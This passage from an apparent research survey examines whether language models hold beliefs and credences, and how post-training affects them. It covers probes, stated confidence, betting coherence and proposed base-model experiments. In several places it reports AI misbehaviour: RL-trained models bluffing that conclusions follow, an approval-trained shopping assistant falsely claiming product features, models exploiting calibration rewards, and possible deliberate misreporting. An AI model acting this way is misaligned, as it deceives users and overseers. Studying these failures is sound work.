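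### A model that gives one verdict for everything

Reinforcement learning can almost completely remove a distinction from a model's answers. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) looked inside models after this had happened. Their models read some facts and rules and had to say whether a conclusion followed. To show that it didn't, a model had to list everything that did follow, and it earned a reward only if the list was correct. Claiming that the conclusion followed earned a smaller reward, even without a proof. When that safe reward was large enough, training produced models that said nearly every conclusion followed.

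The researchers fitted a probe before reinforcement learning and left it unchanged. In ten models that had stopped reporting the truth, the probe's AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99, so it nearly always gave a higher score to a conclusion that followed than to one that didn't. Bottman and Oblomkov infer that these models were bluffing, since they still represented the truth.

But the scores of the false conclusions had also risen, and with its original cutoff the probe now classified 55% to 98% of them as derivable. The wishful inference described earlier could explain this. If the model's credence in every conclusion had risen because claiming it was rewarded, the scores would also be too high but keep their order. AUROC measures only the order, so it can't rule this out. The rise could equally come from the probe picking up the answer the model was about to give.

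How much a model still appears to use a piece of information can also depend on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or log-odds. In the shopping experiment of Liang and colleagues, the researchers changed only whether the product had the feature, according to the assistant's information. This changed how often the assistant claimed the feature by 76 percentage points before RLHF, but by only 30 afterwards. In log-odds, the effect fell from 4.0 to 3.0, so about three quarters of it remained. Users will notice the drop in percentage points, but the log-odds suggest that most of the model's sensitivity to the facts was still there, beneath a strong general tendency to claim the feature.

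### Fine-tuning that installs a posterior

Besides preserving or discarding what the base model had, post-training can connect a model's answers to information it already represented. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that in some base models, a probe could perfectly separate true from false negated statements, such as "Paris is not in France", while the models' answers were poor. One base model, from the Apertus family, tended to give the opposite of the correct answer. SFT corrected the answers without changing the probe's accuracy.

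In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning can also add beliefs. In their task, a model recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds. After each round, it is told which flight the user wanted, and it has to infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. The set of possible preferences is small enough for the researchers to compute the ideal posterior after every choice.

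One experiment compared two versions of Gemma-2-9B, both fine-tuned from the same chat model. The first was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which are sometimes wrong about what the user wants, and the second on the flights that users actually wanted. In the last round, the first model agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the original chat model was close to chance. Probes could decode approximate priors and posteriors from both fine-tuned models, more accurately from the first, but almost nothing from the original. Training with log loss on users' real choices should also produce Bayesian forecasts if there is enough data, so the second model may have done worse partly because its training was limited.

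To test whether the models used these beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues moved the activations towards their typical values for a user with a particular strong preference. They checked whether the recommendation changed when the ideal assistant's would, and stayed the same otherwise. The model trained on Bayesian recommendations scored 77% on this test and the other only 52%. In the first model, the intervention worked in the middle layers but had little effect in later ones, even though a probe could still decode the belief there.

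Tsvilodub and colleagues also used an explicit formula to calculate the best flight from the decoded beliefs. For the first model, this was barely better than its own recommendations (86% against 84%). For the second it was clearly better (78% against 69%), so that model had information about the user that it wasn't using. They chose where to intervene by studying the first model, which may exaggerate the difference in the intervention test, but the formula doesn't have this problem.

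This result fits with those of Li and colleagues. SFT increased the use of a belief when the ideal assistant's recommendations depended on what users had revealed about their preferences, and reduced it when the writer of the artificial examples ignored the nuisance symbols. The flight models also show that a posterior decoded from a chat model need not come from its base model. Only a comparison with the earlier model can establish that it survived.

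### Beliefs that a probe can find but decisions don't use

A credence fails Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use if a probe can decode it but it has no effect on what the model does. Interpretationists attribute beliefs on the basis of behaviour. On either account, decoding alone can't show that the model still believes what its base model believed.

The SFT networks of Li and colleagues are harder to classify, because the nuisance belief still shaped their forecasts but hardly affected their decisions. A representationalist can say the belief survived, since it guides part of what the network does. An interpretationist has to explain both kinds of behaviour together, and could reasonably say that the network has a belief about the nuisance variable but doesn't care about that variable when choosing an answer.

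That would be sensible, because when 2a and 2b earn the same, letting a belief about the nuisance variable decide between them gains nothing. A person who knows that it's raining in another city doesn't stop believing it just because it doesn't affect today's plans. U can measure the loss of a belief only if the belief matters to the decision.

Li and colleagues came close to such a test. They froze each trained network and fitted a new output layer for a task whose reward did depend on the nuisance variable. The new layer reached 95% of the attainable reward after 154 to 244 steps on the base model, and after 233 to 432 steps on networks trained under a penalty. On the SFT networks, it didn't reach that level within 2,000 steps. Probes could still decode the information from those networks, but the signal had become so small that the new layer was slow to learn from it with ordinary training.

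Someone who thinks a belief must be available for new decisions could therefore deny that these networks still had one, while a looser standard would require only a state that carries the information and affects some of the output. Applying the stricter standard to a deployed assistant would need a different test, because users can't fit a new output layer and can only write a prompt for which the represented information is useful.

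## Whether one underlying belief predicts what an assistant says and does

Users can ask a deployed assistant about the same uncertain fact in many ways, even though they can't look inside it. If the assistant has a credence in that fact, that one number should explain all of its answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026) test this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. Like interpretationists, they judge a belief by how well it predicts behaviour.

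### One number for sixteen answers

The test covers three domains, with 500 cases in each. In the first, a model reads a patient's profile, and the question is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, whose players try to identify the werewolves secretly among them, and the question is whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment, and the question is whether the average response was higher in one condition than in the other.

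For each case, the model responds to 16 prompts. In three, it estimates how likely the event is, as a number, a range, or a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In the other 13, it makes a yes/no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these come in matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt is an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. In the second, missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. The third is a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. A model that maximises its expected score should answer yes to all three if its credence is above 20%. The other sets use thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

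Smolin and Wilder assign each case a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. The stated probability varies around z, and each yes/no response follows

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

where α and β are constants for each prompt and β is positive. A higher z can therefore only make "yes" more likely. The slope β sets how sharply the model switches. Suppose two models are equally likely to say yes or no when z is 20%. At a z of 33.3%, a model with a slope of 3 says yes 89% of the time, and a model with a slope of 0.5 only 59%. Without the restriction to such simple curves, a single number could encode any behaviour at all.

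After fitting the curves on some cases, Smolin and Wilder tested them on new ones. They inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. They also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for less capable models, because those models' decisions rose only weakly and noisily with z. Using two hidden numbers per case, or more flexible curves, brought no detectable improvement.

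In a harder version of the test, the fitting excluded both the kind of prompt being predicted, such as bets, and its domain. For the most capable models, the predictions still put nearly all pairs in the right order and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. They were considerably less accurate for weaker models, which also tended to treat equivalent prompts differently. These models often required a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the same decision described another way.

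### A belief without a forecast of text

This test doesn't use token probabilities, so a model can pass it without having a posterior predictive over text. A model's bets can reveal its credence even if it gives every answer with probability 1, as with the coin caller that switches sides when the payoffs change. For example, suppose a model maximises its expected score and loses 1 point if its bet is wrong. If it accepts the bet when a win gains 4 points but declines when a win gains 2, its credence is between 20% and 33.3%.

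Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and did not identify any as a base model. Their results therefore can't show whether post-training preserved these beliefs, created them or made them less coherent. More capable models did better, but that doesn't settle the question either, because the models differ in both pretraining and post-training.

A coherent belief may also be wrong. A model that judged kidney disease by age alone could answer all 16 prompts consistently and still misjudge many patients. Coherence doesn't show that the belief is sincere either, since a model that had learned to play an alarmist doctor could keep up the role in every answer. None of the prompts changes the audience or gives the model a reason to stop playing the role.

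The prompts also tell the model to reason before it answers. A capable model might estimate the probability in writing each time and then apply the stated rule, so its answers would be coherent because it repeated a similar calculation. Smolin and Wilder found that such reasoning affects the belief itself. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each. Which line of reasoning a model had written typically accounted for about half of the variation in its answers to the same case. Answers that followed one line of reasoning still helped to predict those that followed another, but usually less well. The weights thus seem to make certain beliefs more likely, but the belief in a given conversation also depends on the reasoning written there.

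### Stated confidence as a measurement

For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Asking such a model for a probability is therefore a good way to measure whatever guides its decisions.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gave earlier evidence that stated numbers can be more useful than output frequencies. It compared RLHF models' stated probabilities with the share of ten sampled replies that gave the most common answer. On trivia questions, stated probabilities had a lower calibration error than answer shares, at 0.068 versus 0.140 for ChatGPT and 0.024 versus 0.078 for GPT-4. Asking ChatGPT for four guesses with probabilities reduced its error on science questions from 0.256 to 0.065. But when Claude 1 gave a single guess on the science questions, its stated probabilities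 were worse than its answer shares.

A stated probability may measure something other than the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models to answer a question and rate their confidence. Later, the models saw their answer again and chose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". In four models that answered without extended reasoning, confidence ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with a median difference of 0.13 in AUROC. For token probabilities, the median difference was about 0.02.

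A simple decision rule could produce that gap. If a model commits to an answer whenever its confidence is high enough, confidence will predict the choice well even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit to its answer, but barely predicted whether the answer was correct. In two Gemma models, activations recorded just after the answer, before any mention of the choice, predicted what the model would later choose.

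The single number that Smolin and Wilder infer could also partly reflect a model's readiness to commit, which would make its statements and decisions agree without making either more accurate. Their check gives some reason to doubt that this is the main factor in capable models. The decisions added little information about the true outcome beyond what the inferred belief already provided, so these models don't seem to have been acting on a much better estimate than the one their answers implied.

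### Rewarding accurate confidence

Ordinary RLVR gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately, because the reward depends only on the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, require the model to state a confidence q as well, and reward it with

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average of (q − c)² is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

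p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

For a given answer, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, as in the earlier example of a model rewarded for the percentage it writes. That maximum is p², which increases with p, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be correct.

Other proper scoring rules can remove the incentive to answer correctly. Suppose the reward subtracts log loss instead, and the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. Giving that answer and stating 60% confidence has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.67, or −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0, which is better. The Brier version avoids this because its penalty never exceeds 1.

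Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B without a KL penalty. The training questions required combining facts from several paragraphs, and they had removed some of those paragraphs. The table shows the results for stated confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error on six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
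| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward for accuracy and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The RLVR model's stated confidence didn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones at all. Yet the token probabilities of the same answers had an AUROC of 0.72, so the model had relevant information that its stated confidence didn't reflect. The base model's stated confidence was poor too, which suggests that the new reward taught the model to report its uncertainty and didn't just preserve an existing skill. As with other kinds of recalibration, good stated confidence after such training is no evidence that the training preserved the base model's credences.

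The incentive also works only as far as training succeeds. On unfamiliar tasks, the model still gave high confidence to several incompatible answers, so its probabilities added up to more than 100%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidences tend to cluster on the same few values for right and wrong answers, even after training with a proper scoring rule. It attributes this to sampling the confidence as text, because the model then learns only from a reward for the finished number. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) examines a wider family of rewards, in which the reward for a correct answer can vary with the stated confidence, and finds that models exploit badly designed ones on practical datasets. Researchers continue to extend the method, as in *RL-ARC* (2026), which also uses the confidence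 that a model expresses about its reasoning.

### Probabilities that don't add up

A set of credences should obey the rules of probability, whether or not the credences are accurate. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about a stock's next daily return, with each question in a separate session. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 40% and 38.33% for two neighbouring ranges, but 81.67% for the combined range instead of their sum, 78.33%. Someone who bought bets on the two ranges and sold a bet on the combined one, at prices set by these probabilities, would profit whatever the return was. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

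The measure of incoherence is the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. It equals the smallest margin within which every forecast could be adjusted to make the whole set coherent. It averaged about 0.2 percentage points for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 points for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence was due to chance, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. Mentioning that the user's phone battery was at 70% made its forecasts less coherent, and some irrelevant remarks increased incoherence about tenfold.

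The error almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions together. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly found that stronger models are mostly coherent within one conversation, while their answers from different conversations often break the rules of probability. A model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one fit them, so coherence within a conversation is weaker evidence that the model already held a belief than coherence across conversations.

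Some newer models are nearly coherent even across conversations. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether a model's direct estimate of a probability matches the one implied by its answers about a hidden cause. Suppose a model gives a news source a 60% chance of being careful, and gives a report a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 40% if it is careless. It should then give the report a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 70%. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol missed the implied figure by 1.5 percentage points and Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, the more inconsistent answers tended to be further from the truth.

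### Acting against a stated probability

Coherent statements would still be poor evidence of belief if the model ignored them when it acted. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models for forecasts and then had them bet against a prediction market's odds. Most could bet sensibly on a fair coin. On real questions, no model's bets matched the side its own forecast favoured in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT-4o models' bets often matched in fewer than half. A model could reasonably move its forecast towards the market's price after seeing it, but this would change which side of the bet was better only if the forecast moved past the price. Better calibration hardly predicted better agreement between forecasts and actions.

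*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models often stated useful confidence levels but kept answering when the penalty for a mistake was high enough that they should have abstained.

A model might have legitimate preferences that an experimenter doesn't know about, such as a dislike of risk. Yamin, Tang and colleagues devised tests that allow for such preferences in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). Suppose a model states a 30% probability of disease for two groups of patients, but diagnoses the disease only in the first. If patients in the first group turn out to be ill more often, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out. The tests cover a broad class of nearly rational agents, including one that maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty for departing from a default policy.

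In four medical tasks, every model's decisions contained some such information. Taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but only about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the strongest models' statements are imperfect but informative summaries of what guides their decisions. They add that passing such tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting. Models that did well on the tests didn't necessarily obey the rules of probability.

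These failures partly reflect older or weaker models, but the tests also differ in which mismatches between stated probabilities and choices they count as failures. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% probability but declines a bet that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. At a credence of 60%, it should accept. If it consistently accepts such bets only when its stated probability exceeds 70%, Smolin and Wilder's method can estimate that threshold and predict its bets almost perfectly. A user who relied only on the stated 60% and the odds would wrongly expect the model to accept.

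## Whether to study base models or deployed assistants

Smolin and Wilder looked for beliefs in models that answer questions and take bets, but the cleanest results on belief states come from networks trained only to predict sequences. A finding about one kind of model may not hold for the other, and researchers disagree about which kind to study.

### What each kind of model offers

A base model is trained only to minimize log loss on text, so a researcher can derive what a good predictor has to represent, such as the posterior over a hidden state. If the text comes from an artificial source, the researcher can also check the network against the exact answer. Nobody can do the same for an assistant whose developers combined several rewards and published few of them. Training also never rewarded the base model for sounding certain or agreeing with a user, although it may imitate writers who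 do both.

People use assistants, though, and evidence about a base model can't settle whether a medical chatbot built from it knows its advice is wrong. Friedman and Duede want researchers to study models in the conversations where people use them, and to vary the weights or system instructions, the prompt, the tools available, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see. For example, an assistant that believes a file is corrupt should say so when asked, and should avoid opening the file even when it has the tools to open it. Researchers can't run most of these tests on a base model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions or use tools.

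A question to a base model is also not addressed to any one person, because many different people might have written the text that contains it. Chan and colleagues note that a base model may answer "C" and then write another quiz question about that answer. Worked examples in the prompt can narrow the range of writers. The base model described earlier gave 40% to an expert, who is right 90% of the time, and 60% to a careless writer, who is right 30% of the time. Each correct example triples the odds of the expert. After four examples, the expert's probability is 98%, and the model's chance of answering the next question correctly has risen from 54% to 89%, with no change in its weights. Chan and colleagues see examples as a possible remedy, but warn that a model may learn only the format of the answers or how often each label occurs.

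Small changes of wording can also change a model's answers, and post-training doesn't always fix this. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) gave OLMo 2 models 192 short stories in which someone moves an object. In one story, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The last sentence begins either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". After the main stage of pretraining, the 13-billion-parameter model did better than chance on such stories with "thinks" and worse than chance without it. But "thinks" also pushed it towards the old location when David had watched the move. SFT and DPO improved its answers to the version without "thinks", but this bias remained. The stories test what a model infers about a character, not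 what the model itself believes, but a test of the model's own beliefs that uses only one wording also risks measuring the effect of that wording.

### From reasoning to belief

Chan and colleagues argue that researchers who study reasoning should give priority to post-trained models, because a test should match what the model learned to do. They imagine image classifiers that learned to tell benign tumours from malignant ones and that guess the gender of older patients badly. This wouldn't show that a classifier trained to recognise gender would have the same bias. They argue that correct reasoning is as incidental to a base model, which learned to produce likely text, as recognising gender is to a tumour classifier.

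The experiment tested 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on two kinds of prompt. In the first kind, such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," the valid conclusion is that Sam made dinner. The second kind replaced the middle sentence with "Sam made dinner", from which nothing follows about Ann. Across 7,600 prompts of each kind, most of the models tended to complete both with the remaining half of the conditional. Two simple mechanisms are enough to produce this pattern, one that picks the name the text hasn't repeated and another that copies the words that followed that name before. A valid conclusion from such a model is therefore poor evidence that it can reason.

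The experiment is less informative about what the models represent. Chan and colleagues recorded only the most likely continuation, so a model could appear not to distinguish valid from invalid arguments even if it gave the valid conclusion a probability near one and the invalid conclusion only slightly more probability than the alternatives. Also, a writer who puts "Therefore" after "Sam made dinner" is probably about to commit the fallacy, so a model that can recognise the mistake could still be right to predict "Ann had lunch". The experiment included no post-trained models, so it doesn't show that they behave differently.

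The argument also applies to a common way of attributing beliefs, reading a base model's answer as its opinion and the answer's probability as its credence. As in the example about Sydney, that probability is a forecast of what people write. The argument doesn't apply to beliefs about a hidden state that the model must infer from context. Inferring the state of the source improves the forecast and so directly lowers log loss. By Chan and colleagues' own principle, a base model is therefore the right place to look for such beliefs.

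The same principle also raises a problem for studying assistants. Post-training rewards single replies, so how often an assistant gives each answer is as incidental to its objective as correct reasoning is to a base model's. Chan and colleagues hold that post-training makes it much more reasonable to treat a reply as a genuine attempt at a correct answer. This is plausible for a model that learned from correct solutions, but less so for one that learned from approval, like Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant.

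Chan and colleagues consider the objection that pretraining data already contain many questions with correct answers. They reply that the data also contain deliberate mistakes, such as a demonstration in OLMo 2's pretraining text of a common error about supply and demand. They accept base models' scores as a rough guide to how good the later assistants will be, but conclude that nobody should assume that findings about base models transfer. Some findings could still transfer, and Du's experiments provide evidence of this for simple facts, since an internal truth direction from the base model still worked in the chat model.

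### Missing base models

To measure what post-training changed, a researcher needs the weights of both the base model and the assistant. Assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run behind an interface, and such interfaces generally give very limited access to a model's internals (CSET, *The Use of Open Models in Research*). Downloadable assistants don't always come with a base model either. Alibaba, for example, released none for Qwen 3 32B (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). OpenAI had already trained its gpt-oss models with reinforcement learning when it published their weights (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025).

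Developers release training data even less often. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The models that do come with their data are mostly research projects. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM and Marin as families released with their data and code.

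Two newer releases help with part of the problem. On 30 November 2026 Ai2, which develops OLMo, released Olmicro, a set of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from throughout training. Two days later a European consortium released Prelude 9B, a base model with checkpoints and training logs. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned version and the data from the last phase are still to come, so nobody can yet follow Prelude from base model to assistant.

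### Base models that have read assistants

Many current base models have learned from instructions and from text that other models wrote. Ettinger and colleagues report that after its main pretraining, Olmo 3 went through a stage of 100 billion tokens that deliberately included instructions with replies and long chains of reasoning. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote some of that reasoning. The developers separated the turns in the sample conversations with blank lines instead of special markers, so the base model may process even a plain-text prompt as the start of a chat.

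Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* states that most "base" releases contain some instruction data. The company therefore also published TrueBase, a 400-billion-parameter checkpoint saved after 10 trillion tokens, before any instruction data was introduced. But the full training set of 17 trillion tokens drew on more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Only 7 trillion tokens came after the TrueBase checkpoint, so if training used all the synthetic text once, TrueBase was trained on at least a trillion tokens of it.

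Filtering can't fully solve the problem. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that developers can't be certain whether a person or a model wrote a given document. The effects may also build up over generations of models. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites research in which models trained repeatedly on generated text forgot rare but valid events.

A base model with such data can still be a good Bayesian forecaster, but the writers it forecasts now include assistants. In the trivia example, suppose that human writers give one answer 70% of the time and assistants give it 99% of the time. If the prompt makes it 40% likely that the writer is an assistant, the correct forecast is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 99%, or about 82%. A researcher who compares this base model with its own chat model at 99% will conclude that post-training added 17 percentage points, although the chat model is 29 points above human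 writers. The other 12 points are already in the base model because it learned partly from the text of models that had been rewarded for sounding certain.

*Gaperon* (2025) found that benchmark questions leak into ordinary pretraining data, and that the filters developers use to select high-quality text probably make this worse. A correct answer on a test of factual knowledge may therefore show only that the model saw the answer in training.

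### Following one model through its training

A compromise is to run the same test on one model at every stage of its training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several model families, including OLMo 2 in four sizes, whose developers published the base model and the versions after SFT, DPO and the final stage. *Coopshift* (2026) compares three stages in each of seven families. Comparing stages shows when in training a change appears, which the first and last models alone can't show.

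Rivière and colleagues used this method for the stories about moved objects, and also tested simpler abilities that the task should require. The 13-billion-parameter model usually gave an object's correct location at the beginning and at the end, but it often named the wrong person when asked who had first put it there. These checks help to separate a missing belief from a failure to follow the story. Rivière and colleagues measured only output probabilities, so a study of the model's own beliefs would also need probes and interventions on the activations.

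A series of checkpoints doesn't always come from a single training run. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base models combine the weights of several late-pretraining runs, whereas the final 1-billion-parameter model comes from one.

Each stage also builds on the one before, so researchers who want to find causes have to repeat a stage with something changed. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) shows that this is practical for a small model. The researchers started from a released 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint, repeated the rest of pretraining, followed by SFT, DPO and RLVR, and trained a control model with the same post-training settings.

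### A test with two bags

A study of a single belief could use a puzzle with an exact answer. Bag A contains 70% red beads and 30% blue, and bag B the reverse. Someone flips a fair coin to choose a bag, then draws beads from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. The study would test whether the model has the right credence that the bag is A, and whether it uses that credence.

Each red bead multiplies the odds of bag A by 7/3, and each blue bead divides them by the same factor. The credence in bag A depends only on how many more red beads than blue have appeared. It is 70% after one red bead, after two red and one blue, and after three red and two blue, although the share of red falls from 100% to 60%. A model that merely copies the share of red will give the wrong credence in all three cases.

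| Quantity | One more red than blue | Three more red than blue |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the bag is A | 70% | 93% |
| Chance that the next bead from this bag is red | 58% | 67% |
| Chance of red if the next bead comes from an evenly mixed third bag | 50% | 50% |
| Better guess if a correct "A" pays 1 and a correct "B" pays 3 | B | A |

The third bag helps prevent a mistake in interpreting probes. In the ordinary puzzle, a probe might recover the credence from the model's forecast of the next bead. If the model is told that the next bead comes from the third bag, that forecast is 50% whatever the first bag is, so a probe that still tracks the first bag must be using something other than the forecast.

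The researchers would start with Olmo 3 7B at the end of its main pretraining, before the instruction data is introduced, and repeat the test after the rest of pretraining and after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model would help separate the effects of reward from those of imitation. Every checkpoint should be given the same plain text, and the post-trained ones should also be given it in their chat template. Some versions of the test should replace the bags with, for example, two printers that make different mistakes, because the bag problem is familiar from textbooks.

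A prompt for the base model has to make clear what the model is forecasting. After "They opened the bag, and it was bag", the right probability for A is 70%, because the next word will report which bag it was. After "My best guess is bag", it is close to 100%, because a competent writer who is 70% confident in A would nearly always guess A. A researcher who used the second wording could mistake an accurate forecast for overconfidence.

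At each checkpoint, the researchers would record the forecast of the next bead, the share of answers that name A, the stated probability and the choice of bet. They would try the base model's probe for the credence and also fit a new one, since training may only have rotated the representation. Then they would edit the activations from the state that means 70% to the one that means 93%. If the model uses this state as a belief, its forecast of red should rise from 58% to 67%, its stated probability should rise to 93%, and its bet should switch from B to A. An edit that changes only the stated probability would suggest the probe has found the model's planned answer.

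The pattern of changes would show what post-training did. If A's share of the answers rises to 100% but the bets still switch at the right point and editing the credence still changes them, training has changed how the model chooses and left the credence intact. If a new probe finds the credence but editing it no longer affects any bet, the model still has the information but its bets don't depend on it. The researchers could also add a user who hopes the bag is A. A higher stated probability with unchanged bets would suggest flattery. If the bets and the decoded credence rise as well, wishful inference is more likely.

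When a change appears at a training stage, the researchers would repeat that stage with altered data and several random seeds. For instance, if SFT seems to stop the credence from affecting decisions, they could train one copy of the model on replies that act on such odds and another on replies that ignore them.

The results might not hold for much larger assistants. On closed models, outside researchers could run only the tests that don't require activations, such as the bets, the stated probabilities and the hopeful user. Experiments on open models would at least show which of these measures follow the internal state most closely, and so which are most trustworthy when activations aren't available.

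### Which attributions carry over

Whether a result about a base model applies to the assistant trained from it depends on the kind of belief and, to some extent, on whether we attribute the belief to the network, the conversation or the character. The table shows what researchers can carry over from base models to assistants, based on the evidence so far, most of which comes from small open models.

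| Attribution | What carries over to the assistant | What to measure again | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state inferred from context | Usually the ability to infer the state | Whether decisions use it | Post-training changed the best probe scores of three Qwen models by at most 0.05. In small networks, SFT cut the use of an irrelevant belief in decisions to 15% of its original level. |
| Factual knowledge | The internal distinction between true and false, for simple statements | Uncertain claims, and whether the assistant says what it represents as true | Probes fitted to base models classified statements in chat models with 81% to 99% accuracy. Training for approval made a shopping assistant claim absent features 68% of the time. |
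| Credence read from answer frequencies | Often part of the ranking of answers by how likely they are to be right, but not the numbers | Calibration and ranking, for each type of question and prompt format | Average calibration error rose from 0.062 to 0.220 across six pairs of models. Chat models' probabilities still helped to predict which answers were right. |
| Stated confidence | Nothing that researchers can assume | Accuracy, agreement with bets, and changes with the audience | A Qwen base model's stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, and a reward for accurate confidence improved it. In the most capable assistants, stated probabilities predicted decisions well. |
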